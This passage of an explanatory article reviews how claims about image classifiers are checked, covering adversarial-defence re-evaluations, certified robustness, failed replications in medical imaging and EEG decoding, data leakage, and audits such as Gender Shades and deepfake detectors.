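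These figures come from only 100 test images, so the sampling margin is about 6 percentage points for the 10.9% and nearly 10 for the 61.8%. The 51-point fall is still far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models or those combined with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

The first version of the re-evaluation was also wrong. Its program ran several searches in a row and measured each search's changes from the picture the previous search had produced instead of from the original, so some perturbations were ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. In the new version, one program saves the perturbed pictures and a separate one checks them against the original defence and data.

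Carlini helped to write all the re-evaluations described so far, but their results do not depend mainly on his judgement, because anyone with the perturbed pictures can measure the changes and run the classifier on them. These checks can reveal such a bug. A failed search is harder to check because there is no picture to examine.

### Testing the attack

Researchers have also developed ways to test an attack before relying on its results. Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) proposed the binarization test, which plants errors for the attack to find. The tester replaces only the last step of the defended network, training the new step to give at least one picture within the budget around each test image a different label from the image itself. An adequate attack should find these errors. The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed the test only 60% of the time, which would have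 been a clear warning that the attack was too weak.

However, the pass rate can't be used to correct the original score. AutoAttack had reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 27.1 points, from 88.9% to 61.8%. If it had found 60% of the errors, the full reduction would be about 45 points, and the true robust accuracy about 44%. Zhang and colleagues reduced accuracy to 11%, so the real errors must have been harder to find than the planted ones. The test can therefore give strong evidence that an attack misses errors, but much weaker evidence that it finds them all.

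*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor and colleagues, 2022) proposes six automatic warning signs that an attack has failed, including a missing or zero gradient and a search that finds a successful picture but returns a later, unsuccessful one. AttackBench (2024) compares attacks on the same models with the same number of queries, and scores each by how close it comes to the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found. This identifies weak attacks, but even the best one may miss smaller perturbations.

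Simple arithmetic can also expose a faulty test. With a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same grey square. The classifier has to give all these squares the same label, so it can be right for only about a tenth of the digits. Carlini describes a paper, accepted by a leading security conference in 2024, that reported over 60% accuracy for its defence at this budget. It also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one, which is impossible with an adequate attack because an attacker can always leave the pictures unchanged. Carlini changed one line of the test code and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers then changed the defence twice, and each time he broke it by altering one more line.

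The same conference had accepted a defence in 2023 with an even stranger result. Attacks that could change each pixel by up to 2.5 reportedly succeeded only about 30% of the time, although a change of 1 is enough to turn any picture into any other.

### A defence from September 2026

Developers now often publish an adaptive attack on their own defence, but the attack's settings can determine the result. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for CLIP that edits one layer of the network so that perturbed pictures produce a strong signal there. If the signal exceeds a threshold, a program alters the picture to counter the perturbation before CLIP classifies it.

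Their adaptive attack tries to fool the classifier while keeping the signal below the threshold. It maximises

loss − β × (signal above the threshold)

where β sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding detection. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255 and ten search steps.

| β | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
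| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

With β = 0.1, the attack cut accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. With β = 1, accuracy rose again to 34.7%, because the search gave so much weight to avoiding detection that it fooled the classifier less often. Wang and colleagues point this out, noting that the undefended model's accuracy also rose. A developer who tested only β = 1 would have reported an accuracy 7.5 points too high.

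The 27.2% figure is an upper bound. An attacker can try all four settings on each picture and keep whichever works, so accuracy under the four together must be 27.2% or lower. Untested values of β between 0.01 and 1 might make the attack stronger still. The attack's formula uses the loss of the edited network and leaves out the program that repairs suspicious pictures, although Tramèr and colleagues recommend that the search for an attack cover the whole defence wherever possible.

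In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also ran seven attacks on ImageNet that ignored the detector. With 50 steps and a budget of 4/255, these never lowered accuracy below 34.6%. An attack that took the detector into account had already lowered it to 27.2%, with 10 steps and a budget of 1/255. Every change allowed by a budget of 1/255 is also allowed by 4/255, so robust accuracy at 4/255 can't be higher than 27.2%, assuming the same test pictures. The defence may still be better than none, since undefended CLIP scored close to zero in nearly all these tests, but the defence's robust accuracy remains unknown.

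### Can attack design be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence thoroughly, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's developers had tested their tool on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. On two of the four, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while Tramèr and colleagues' attacks broke the defences completely.

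This argument rules out a single fixed attack that works on every defence, but not a program that reads a defence's code and designs a new attack for it, as a researcher would. Tramèr and colleagues say they needed only known techniques, as do Zhang and colleagues. The skill lay in working out which to apply and continuing until the defence failed or they had tried everything, and much of that is programming.

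*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, tested whether language models could break defences. Their agent broke 75% of defences written like homework exercises but only 13% of real defences in their original research code. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the 13% is a poor guide to what they can do now. Automated attacks would be useful even if they often failed, because a successful one is easy to check.

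### Proof instead of search

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a certain budget can change the label of a given picture. A stronger attack can't overturn a correct proof. The proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. If a developer can prove that 40% of test pictures keep their correct labels and the best attack leaves 55% correct, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

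For a linear classifier, the proof is simple. In the earlier example with 150,528 inputs and weights averaging 0.01 in size, changing every input by one brightness level could move the score by at most 5.9. Such a change therefore can't alter the label of any picture whose score is more than 5.9 from the point where the label changes.

A verification program can calculate the range of values that each step of a neural network could produce and pass these ranges on to the next step. The ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose an input x can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, and a network copies it twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the range of each copy calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up over many layers, and the program may fail to certify a picture even when no permitted change could alter the network's classification.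 More exact methods take much longer to run on large networks.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each one, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If an attacker shifts the picture by δ, all the noisy copies shift with it. When δ is small compared with σ, the new copies cover nearly the same range of pictures as the old ones, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, p falls to

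Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever

‖δ‖ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

The certified radius of 1.16 is small for a picture with 150,528 inputs. Changing every input by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of √150,528 × 8/255, or 12.2, more than ten times the radius. If the change is spread evenly over the whole picture, the radius covers only about three quarters of one brightness level per input. It also covers changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 (a norm of 1), but not two (a norm of 1.41). The proof does not cover larger changes, which may or may not alter the label.

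Running more noisy copies increases the radius only a little. The program has to estimate a lower limit for p from the votes. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is still only 1.91. For a radius of 12.2, fewer than one copy in 10¹³⁰ could get a different label. Adding more noise would also increase the radius, but reaching 12.2 at p = 0.99 would require a σ of 5.2, more than five times the difference between black and white, and nothing in the picture would be recognisable.

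The certificate applies to the whole voting procedure, so a company that saves time by running the network once on the original picture loses the guarantee. There is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong, because the lower limit on p comes from random samples. Each certificate covers only one picture and changes to it within a certain radius, measured by the L2 norm. A sticker usually changes thousands of colour values by a large amount, which puts the altered picture far outside that radius.

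A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that are labelled correctly and have a certified radius of at least a given size. Certified accuracy still doesn't show what the classifier recognises. A network that returns "cow" whenever it detects enough grass could receive a certificate for every picture of a cow in a meadow, since small changes to the pixels don't remove the grass.

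## When other teams repeat a published study

Most teams checking a published classifier have less to work with than Carlini, who could break a defence by changing one line of its released test code. They may have to write the program from the paper's description, train it on different images and test it on images from different patients. If their score is lower, the original claim may be wrong, or the new team may have made a mistake or used worse images.

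Reproduction means running the same method on the same data again, while replication means testing the same claim with new data or a new program. (Some researchers use the two words the other way round.) A repetition can fail in four ways, with different consequences for the original claim:

- Nobody can rebuild the method, because the paper leaves out code, data or settings. The claim is unchecked, which does not make it false.
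- The rebuilt method scores lower than the original. The fault may lie with either team, or with differences between their images.
- The model fails on new data, although its original score was accurate. The ability is narrower than the claim.
- The original score returns, but further tests show that it comes from something other than the claimed ability.

### Papers that leave out the method

Within months of the first COVID-19 cases, researchers had published hundreds of papers on classifiers for chest X-rays and CT scans (X-ray images of slices through the body). In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 319 relevant papers from January to early October 2020, of which 254 used deep learning. They checked these 254 against a list of what such a study has to report, and excluded 215 that lacked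 at least one essential item. Of the excluded papers, 132 did not adequately explain how the developers chose their final model, 125 did not explain how they prepared the images, and 105 left out details of the training.

Choosing the final model by its test score can inflate that score. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and tests them all on the same 100 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 92% on average by luck alone. A second team that trains one network from the published description should expect 85%, and would find nothing in the paper to explain the difference.

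After similar checks on papers that used older methods, 61 papers remained. Only 13 came with code, and only seven included trained weights. The X-ray classifiers among them had reported accuracies of 88% to 99%, but Roberts and colleagues judged that none of the 61 models had potential clinical use. They found a high risk of bias in 54 of the papers and could not rule it out in the rest. A common problem was that the patients without COVID-19 were children.

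This is a judgement about the evidence, and a badly documented classifier might still work. It also covers papers written in a hurry during the first year of a pandemic, so the proportions may not apply to medical imaging in general. Another review, *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, was only slightly more favourable, classing 12 of 463 papers as mature.

### A retinopathy classifier that scored lower

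In 2016 a team at Google published a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. It used photographs of the back of the eye to detect cases serious enough to refer to a specialist, and its AUC was 0.99 on two test sets. The study strongly influenced medical imaging, but Google did not release the code or most of the training images.

Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, rebuilt Google's classifier from the published description. They used the same network design, prepared the images the same way and averaged the predictions of ten networks, as Google had. They trained it on public photographs from EyePACS, the American screening programme that had also supplied many of Google's images. They tested it on other EyePACS photographs and on Messidor-2, a public collection of 1,748 images that Google had also used. The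 table gives sensitivity and specificity at the threshold each team chose for high sensitivity.

| Test images and measure | Google | Voets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, AUC | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| EyePACS, sensitivity | 97.5% | 90.6% |
| EyePACS, specificity | 93.4% | 84.7% |
| Messidor-2, AUC | 0.990 | 0.853 |
| Messidor-2, sensitivity | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| Messidor-2, specificity | 93.9% | 71.2% |

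The 95% interval for the Messidor-2 AUC is 0.835 to 0.871, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Voets and colleagues list four possible reasons: different images and labels, settings that suited Google's data better, an error in the original study, and a mistake of their own. They cannot tell which of these caused the gap.

The labels are a serious candidate. Google had eye specialists grade every image again, with several grades for many of them, while the public images came with one grade each. For Messidor-2, the public grades were also per patient and recorded the worse of the two eyes. A healthy eye therefore counted as diseased if the patient's other eye was diseased, and a classifier that correctly gave it a low score lost marks. If a share m of the images labelled positive are really healthy, and they score like other healthy images, then

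measured AUC = (1 − m) × true AUC + m × 0.5

If the true AUC were 0.951, as on the EyePACS images, m would have to be about 22% to lower the measured AUC to 0.853. Voets and colleagues do not report how many labels were wrong in this way, so the calculation shows only that the effect could be large.

The source of the training images may also have mattered. Google's team told Voets and colleagues that a network trained on a single collection can depend on that collection's cameras and patients, and that this had changed the AUC by as much as 10% in Google's own experiments. The number of images is a less likely cause. Voets and colleagues had 57,146 images for training and tuning, about half as many as Google, but Google's results had levelled off at around 40,000.

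When Voets and colleagues first tried to rebuild the classifier, Google had not published settings such as how fast to adjust the weights. Their results improved considerably once they could use those settings, so the incomplete description had certainly caused part of the gap between their first results and Google's. A team that stopped after the first attempt would have blamed the method for the whole gap.

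Voets and colleagues could not confirm that the published method reaches an AUC of 0.99 when other people apply it to public images. They do not think their results invalidate the original study's main finding, that deep learning can detect retinopathy.

### COVID-19 classifiers in other hospitals

The retinopathy study could not distinguish the effect of a weaker method from that of weaker data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) had more control because they trained the networks themselves and tested the same networks in two places.

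DeGrave and colleagues' first collection mixed sources, as many early COVID-19 papers had. It combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and other websites with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. They call this near worst-case confounding, because every difference between the sources coincides with the diagnosis. The second collection should have been less confounded, since all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and one research team had published both the COVID-19 images and the others.

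The networks did well on new images from the collection they had trained on, but those trained on the first collection lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, so using a single region had not solved the problem.

Part of the fall might have come from differences in the labels. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can have COVID-19 without visible lung damage. The images from publications probably showed more obvious disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, as it did when they tried simpler networks.

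DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts. Heat maps often highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the left or right side, and these differed in style between the sources. The researchers swapped the letters between a COVID-19 image and another image. The letters typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the other letters lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The networks' predictions also changed when the researchers moved the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the picture, although collarbone position is not a sign of COVID-19.

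The networks probably used some real signs of disease as well. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make ordinary X-rays resemble COVID-19 X-rays, and it clouded the lungs much as a radiologist would expect. It also added markers and changed the image borders.

Unlike the tests that covered the lungs, a test at another hospital leaves every shortcut in place and relies on the shortcuts being different there, but some are the same. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If men made up more of the COVID-19 patients at both hospitals, a network that detected sex would score better at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the performance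 that remained in the other collection depended on shortcuts.

### Recognising objects from brain recordings

In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify which of 40 ImageNet classes a person was looking at, using an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The team also used the recordings to train an image classifier, which they presented as the first driven by human brain signals.

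Six people had watched 2,000 pictures for half a second each. All 50 pictures of one class appeared in a row, followed by ten seconds of blank screen and then the next class. The researchers trained the network on most of the EEG recordings from each block and tested it on some of the rest. An EEG signal drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as changes in the skin under the electrodes. Two recordings made a few seconds apart therefore resemble each other whatever is on the screen, and a network could identify the right class by detecting which block a recording came from.

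Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, first reproduced the original result. The released code scored 93.7% on the released recordings, higher than the published figure. The network still scored 92.9% when it received only one millisecond of each recording, starting at a random moment. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over time, so this suggested that the network was using a steady state that lasted through the whole block.

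When Li and colleagues trained the network on five people and tested it on the sixth, accuracy fell to 2.7%. Differences in brains and electrode positions between people could explain the drop, so they made new recordings of one person who saw the same pictures in random order. Every classifier they tried scored at chance. They then gave all the recordings in a block the same arbitrary label, although the block now contained pictures of many classes. Without a filter to remove the slow drift, the classifiers identified the block with nearly perfect accuracy.

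The claim about the image classifier also failed. Li and colleagues replaced the brain-derived numbers with random ones, arranged so that pictures of the same class had similar numbers. They could fit the image classifier to these just as well, so it gained nothing from the brain recordings.

### The original authors' reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, concede that they had used recordings without the filter described in their earlier paper, and that the slow drift had inflated the 83%. But with proper filtering, a newer network of theirs still reached 48.8% on the same recordings, using only rapid signals between 55 and 95 cycles per second, which they consider unlikely to carry slow drift.

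Palazzo and colleagues also tested directly whether their networks were identifying the time of a recording. If so, the networks should assign the blank screen between two blocks to the class shown just before or just after it. Guessing would do this 5% of the time, and the networks did it between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time. Palazzo and colleagues blame the failure with random order on the conditions of Li and colleagues' experiment. They say the participant, who watched for more than 23 minutes with no reported break, may have stopped paying attention. Sessions in the original experiment lasted about four minutes.

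The reply's serious weakness is the lack of a test in which the networks recognise objects and cannot use the time as a clue. Palazzo and colleagues ran their own experiment with pictures in random order, in sessions of about 11.5 minutes, and their networks also scored at chance. They attribute this result to the random design as well. The blank-screen test is also less decisive than it looks, because a blank screen changes the brain's activity. A network might fail to recognise the block from a blank even if it had used the block to classify the pictures.

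A much larger experiment makes inattention a less convincing explanation. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, recorded one man's EEG as he looked at 40,000 pictures in random order, in ten sessions over about half a year. His brain responded clearly when the pictures appeared in all 100 runs. The best classifier reached 5.1% accuracy, and the type of network used in the original study reached 2.2%. With this many recordings, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, so 5.1% is well above chance. EEG therefore contains a little information about the object, but far less than the original study claimed.

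The same group later tested the newer network. In *Confounds in the Data*, Ahmed and colleagues report that it scored at chance on pictures shown in random order, but between 80% and 99% on unfiltered recordings labelled by block. Filtering did not always remove the problem, since another network still identified the block from one participant's filtered recordings 84% of the time.

In a further paper in 2023, the critics averaged recordings from several pictures of the same class and found that some methods then did better than chance, though the original group's did not. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024), in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''*, call that evaluation ineffective and unfair. Both sides now reject the 82.9% figure as a measure of how well the network recognises objects.

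### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a flaw in how researchers collect, prepare or split their data gives a model information about the test answers that it would not have in real use. In the brain recordings, that information was the time of recording. Leakage differs from memorising the test set because it can occur even when all the test recordings are new, if they are too closely related to the training recordings.

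Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed reviews from many areas of science and found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They group the causes into three broad types. Researchers may fail to keep the training and test data separate, for example by putting one X-ray of a patient in the training set and another in the test set. They may give the model information that it would not have in actual use. They may also test it on data that do not represent the cases the claim is about. Other researchers had already found reason to examine the papers counted, so the total is not an estimate of how common leakage is.

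A test on outside data can still include images used in training. Roberts and colleagues examined 61 COVID-19 papers in detail, and 13 of them reported a test on images from another source. In one of the 13, the test collection included both collections the developers had used for training.

Even when pictures are shown in random order, brain recordings can leak information between training and test data. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined a public dataset in which ten people each saw 72 pictures from six categories, 72 times per picture. Researchers had usually split the recordings at random, so the network was trained and tested on responses to the same pictures. It could learn the response to a particular picture of a face without learning what responses to faces have in common. Kilgallen and colleagues counted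 this flaw in 18 of the 19 papers that used the dataset.

Kilgallen and colleagues had enough information to rebuild the methods in only seven of the papers. They tested each trained network twice, once on new responses to pictures used in its training and once on responses to pictures that were not. The difference suggested that the published accuracies were too high by 4.46% to 7.42%, and that the most accurate networks were the most overrated. The later papers' improvements over the original study appeared to vanish.

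They also sorted the pictures into meaningless categories, and the networks could still predict these. A simple calculation shows how. If a network recognises the individual picture in a share r of the trials, remembers its category and guesses among six categories in the rest, its accuracy is

r + (1 − r) / 6

If a classifier recognised the picture in only 6% of trials, its accuracy would rise from 16.7% to 21.7%, even if the categories were meaningless. In an earlier paper, *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (2024), two of the same researchers, Kilgallen and Pearlmutter, found that almost any classification method could learn to identify individual objects when given only their categories.

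More papers now warn about these errors, but some studies still make them. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026), a study of reconstructing pictures from EEG, warns that recording in blocks can greatly inflate results and limits its claims accordingly. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, describes one study that made altered copies of its recordings before splitting them into training and test sets, so copies of the same recording could end up in both. Another study cut each period of imagining into pieces before the split, which created a similar risk.

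### Sexual orientation and criminality from faces

Some researchers have claimed that a classifier can infer private traits from a photograph of a face. When other teams repeat these studies, it is especially important to separate whether the accuracy recurs with new photographs from what it would show if it did.

In 2018 Wang and Kosinski reported that a classifier could distinguish gay from heterosexual people in pictures from a dating website. Given one picture of each, it correctly identified which person was gay 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. People managed 61% and 54%. Leuner (2019) repeated the study with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites and obtained 68% for men and 77% for women. The repeat therefore also found that a classifier could make the distinction, although its accuracy for men was clearly lower than in the first study.

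Wang and Kosinski had connected their results to a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Leuner's other experiments make it hard to draw that conclusion. A classifier given only heavily blurred faces, which kept little more than colour and brightness, still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Colour and brightness can reflect how people take and choose their dating profile pictures. Deliberate changes to make-up, glasses and facial hair did not alter the predictions, so those cues do not fully explain the accuracy. Leuner leaves open how much of it comes from the shape of the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle, so the result supports a claim about dating profiles but not about faces in general.

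The evidence that classifiers can recognise criminality from photographs is weaker still. In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported nearly 90% accuracy in separating photographs of 730 Chinese men whom the police had identified as criminals from photographs of 1,126 other men. The police had supplied or published the first set, and the second came from the internet. Bowyer and colleagues (2020) argue that such differences between sources created the illusion that the classifiers could recognise criminals. A network could learn differences in clothing, expression or image processing, just as the COVID-19 networks learned the markers on X-rays.

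Repeating Wu and Zhang's method on the same photographs would probably give the same accuracy, but it would not address this objection. A useful replication would need photographs of both groups taken by the same people, with the same camera and for the same purpose. Even then, the label would record whom the police had identified, which depends on policing and the courts as well as on what the men had done.

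### Repetitions that succeed

Successful repetitions are easier to overlook than failures. A team that obtains the expected score often mentions it in a sentence and moves on to its own experiment, as Li and colleagues did with the 93.7%. Other teams confirm a finding without calling their work a replication. Because nobody has a comparable count of the successes, the published failures alone are not enough to estimate how often claims about classifiers fail.

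Other teams have confirmed that classifiers can detect retinopathy. Voets and colleagues cite three other studies in which a classifier did well, and note that the American regulator approved a product to detect the disease in 2018. In one of the three, Ting and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on images from Singapore's screening programme and measured an AUC of 0.936 for cases that need a specialist. On ten other collections of images, from several countries and ethnic groups, the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. These figures are all below Google's 0.99, but together they are better evidence that a classifier can detect the disease in new patients than a second 0.99 on Google's own test images would be.

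## Audits of products in use

Voets and colleagues could read a description of the classifier they were rebuilding, but someone who buys a face-analysis service or a detector of faked photographs usually gets neither the method nor the training images. Outsiders can test such a product by using it. They assemble pictures without the vendor having a say in the choice, establish the correct labels themselves, submit every picture as a customer would and count the errors for each group of pictures. This kind of audit can measure how often a product fails and on which pictures, but it can't explain why.

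### Gender Shades

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its program as Face++. Existing test sets contained too few people with darker skin to measure how well such programs work for them. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience.

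Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they have many women in parliament and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled each person male or female based on their name, title (such as "Mr" or "Ms") and appearance. They acknowledge that these two labels don't cover everyone's gender, but the products they tested returned no others.

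| Group | People (approx.) | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Reporting errors by skin type alone or by sex alone would have hidden much of this. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so its errors were concentrated among women, especially darker-skinned women. The groups are large enough to support the main result, since IBM's 34.7% error rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The 0.8% rate for lighter-skinned men, however, represents only three misclassified people.

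The portraits were evenly lit and showed people facing the camera, so the products might well do worse on ordinary snapshots. A more serious problem is that nearly all the darker-skinned people came from the African parliaments, whose photographers may have used different cameras and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, and error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women. That check is useful but limited, since only about 27 of the 437 South Africans were lighter-skinned women.

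The overall figure depends heavily on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the parliamentarians but only 4.4% of IJB-A. (A caption in the paper gives the 4.4% to Adience, but the paper's own totals fit only IJB-A.) If IBM's error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall error on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people would be

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 = 5.1%

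IBM could have more than halved its published error rate without changing the product at all.

### What the companies did next

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same portraits and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The three companies in the first audit had all released new versions of their products within seven months of it.

| Product | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
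|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Being named in public seems to have made companies fix their products. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier error rates, and the three named companies may have been planning new versions anyway. It also used the same portraits twice, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to other faces. The companies knew what kind of test they had failed, and could have fixed the weakness on official portraits without fixing it elsewhere.

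IBM had tested the new version of its classifier on a similar set of politicians and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. Different pictures or a different rule for counting uncertain answers could explain some of this gap, but a customer who read only IBM's figure would have expected about a fifth of the errors that the auditors found.

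Amazon objected that the auditors had used an outdated version, and that police customers use the product to match faces to identities, which is a different task from guessing a person's sex. The second objection is partly right, because an error rate of 31.4% on sex labels doesn't measure how often Amazon's product would pick out the wrong suspect. But Amazon also sold the labelling feature, which the audit tested directly. As for the first objection, the vendor of an online service can replace the model overnight, so an audit result applies only to the service as it was when tested and should be reported with the date of the test.

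### Failures hidden inside a good average

Buolamwini and Gebru knew before they started which groups to compare, but often nobody has recorded the groups that matter. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) describe what happens when one label covers several kinds of case and a classifier is much worse at some of them.

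One example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is collapsed lung. Many X-rays with that label show patients who already have a chest drain, the tube that some networks have used as a shortcut. A network the researchers trained on a large public collection had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain are the ones a screening program could help, because doctors may not have noticed the collapse yet.

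An overall score is most misleading when the difficult cases are rare. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 fractures, 950 of them obvious and 50 subtle, and a program finds 98% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is (931 + 20) / 1,000, or 95.1%. But a hospital that bought the program to catch fractures its doctors overlook would be relying mostly on its 40% sensitivity to subtle ones. A test set of 200 fractures in the same proportions would contain only ten subtle ones, and the margin of error on the 40% would be about 30 percentage points.

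Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to look for hidden groups. Experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test images accordingly. This is thorough but takes a lot of work, and it misses any kind the experts did not think of. A reviewer can instead look for patterns in the classifier's errors, or a program can sort similar images into clusters and compare their error rates. Both take less work, but a reviewer sees only patterns that stand out, and the clusters may not correspond to anything medically important.

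### Detectors of generated images

Newsrooms, insurers and courts now want to know whether a picture came from an image generator. Many companies sell classifiers meant to detect this. The classifiers are trained on real and generated pictures to pick up traces that generators leave, such as regularities in fine texture.

Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from material that people circulated or submitted to a detection site in 2024, including 1,975 images. Openly available image detectors had an AUC about 45% lower on these images than on earlier benchmarks. If a detector's AUC was close to 1 on the earlier benchmarks, a fall of that size would leave it at about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. People tend to submit pictures that they find hard to judge, so the set is probably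 harder than typical pictures on social media, and both generators and detectors have changed since 2024. The results are still strong evidence that high scores on the earlier benchmarks did not carry over to pictures in circulation.

Part of the reason may be how researchers assembled the training data. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of generated images. Its real photographs were JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail in small blocks, which leaves a faint grid. The generated images were PNG files, which discard nothing, and came in a few fixed sizes, while the photographs varied in size. A network could therefore separate the two groups by compression and image size without learning anything about image generators.

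A detector that has learned to associate the block traces left by compression with real photographs fails once a generated picture circulates, because websites and messaging apps usually compress uploads and so add those traces. When Grommelt and colleagues matched the compression and size of the real and generated training pictures, their detectors became less sensitive to compression and performed more than 11 percentage points better on pictures from generators they had not trained on. An auditor can apply the same control to a finished product by saving all the test pictures in the same format and at the same size before submitting them.

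### Detectors that look for a watermark

Google and Meta instead have their generators add an invisible watermark to every picture, and their detectors look for it. Google calls its system SynthID. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a checking site for it, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that Google opened the site to the public on 7 October 2026.

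A watermark detector tests whether a picture carries the mark of a participating company, which is a narrower question than whether the picture is fake. A negative result means only that the detector found no mark. According to Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website*, Google's site covers pictures from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, but not from Meta. The mark also doesn't show which part of a picture is artificial, so a photograph with a retouched sky can get the same result as a wholly invented scene.

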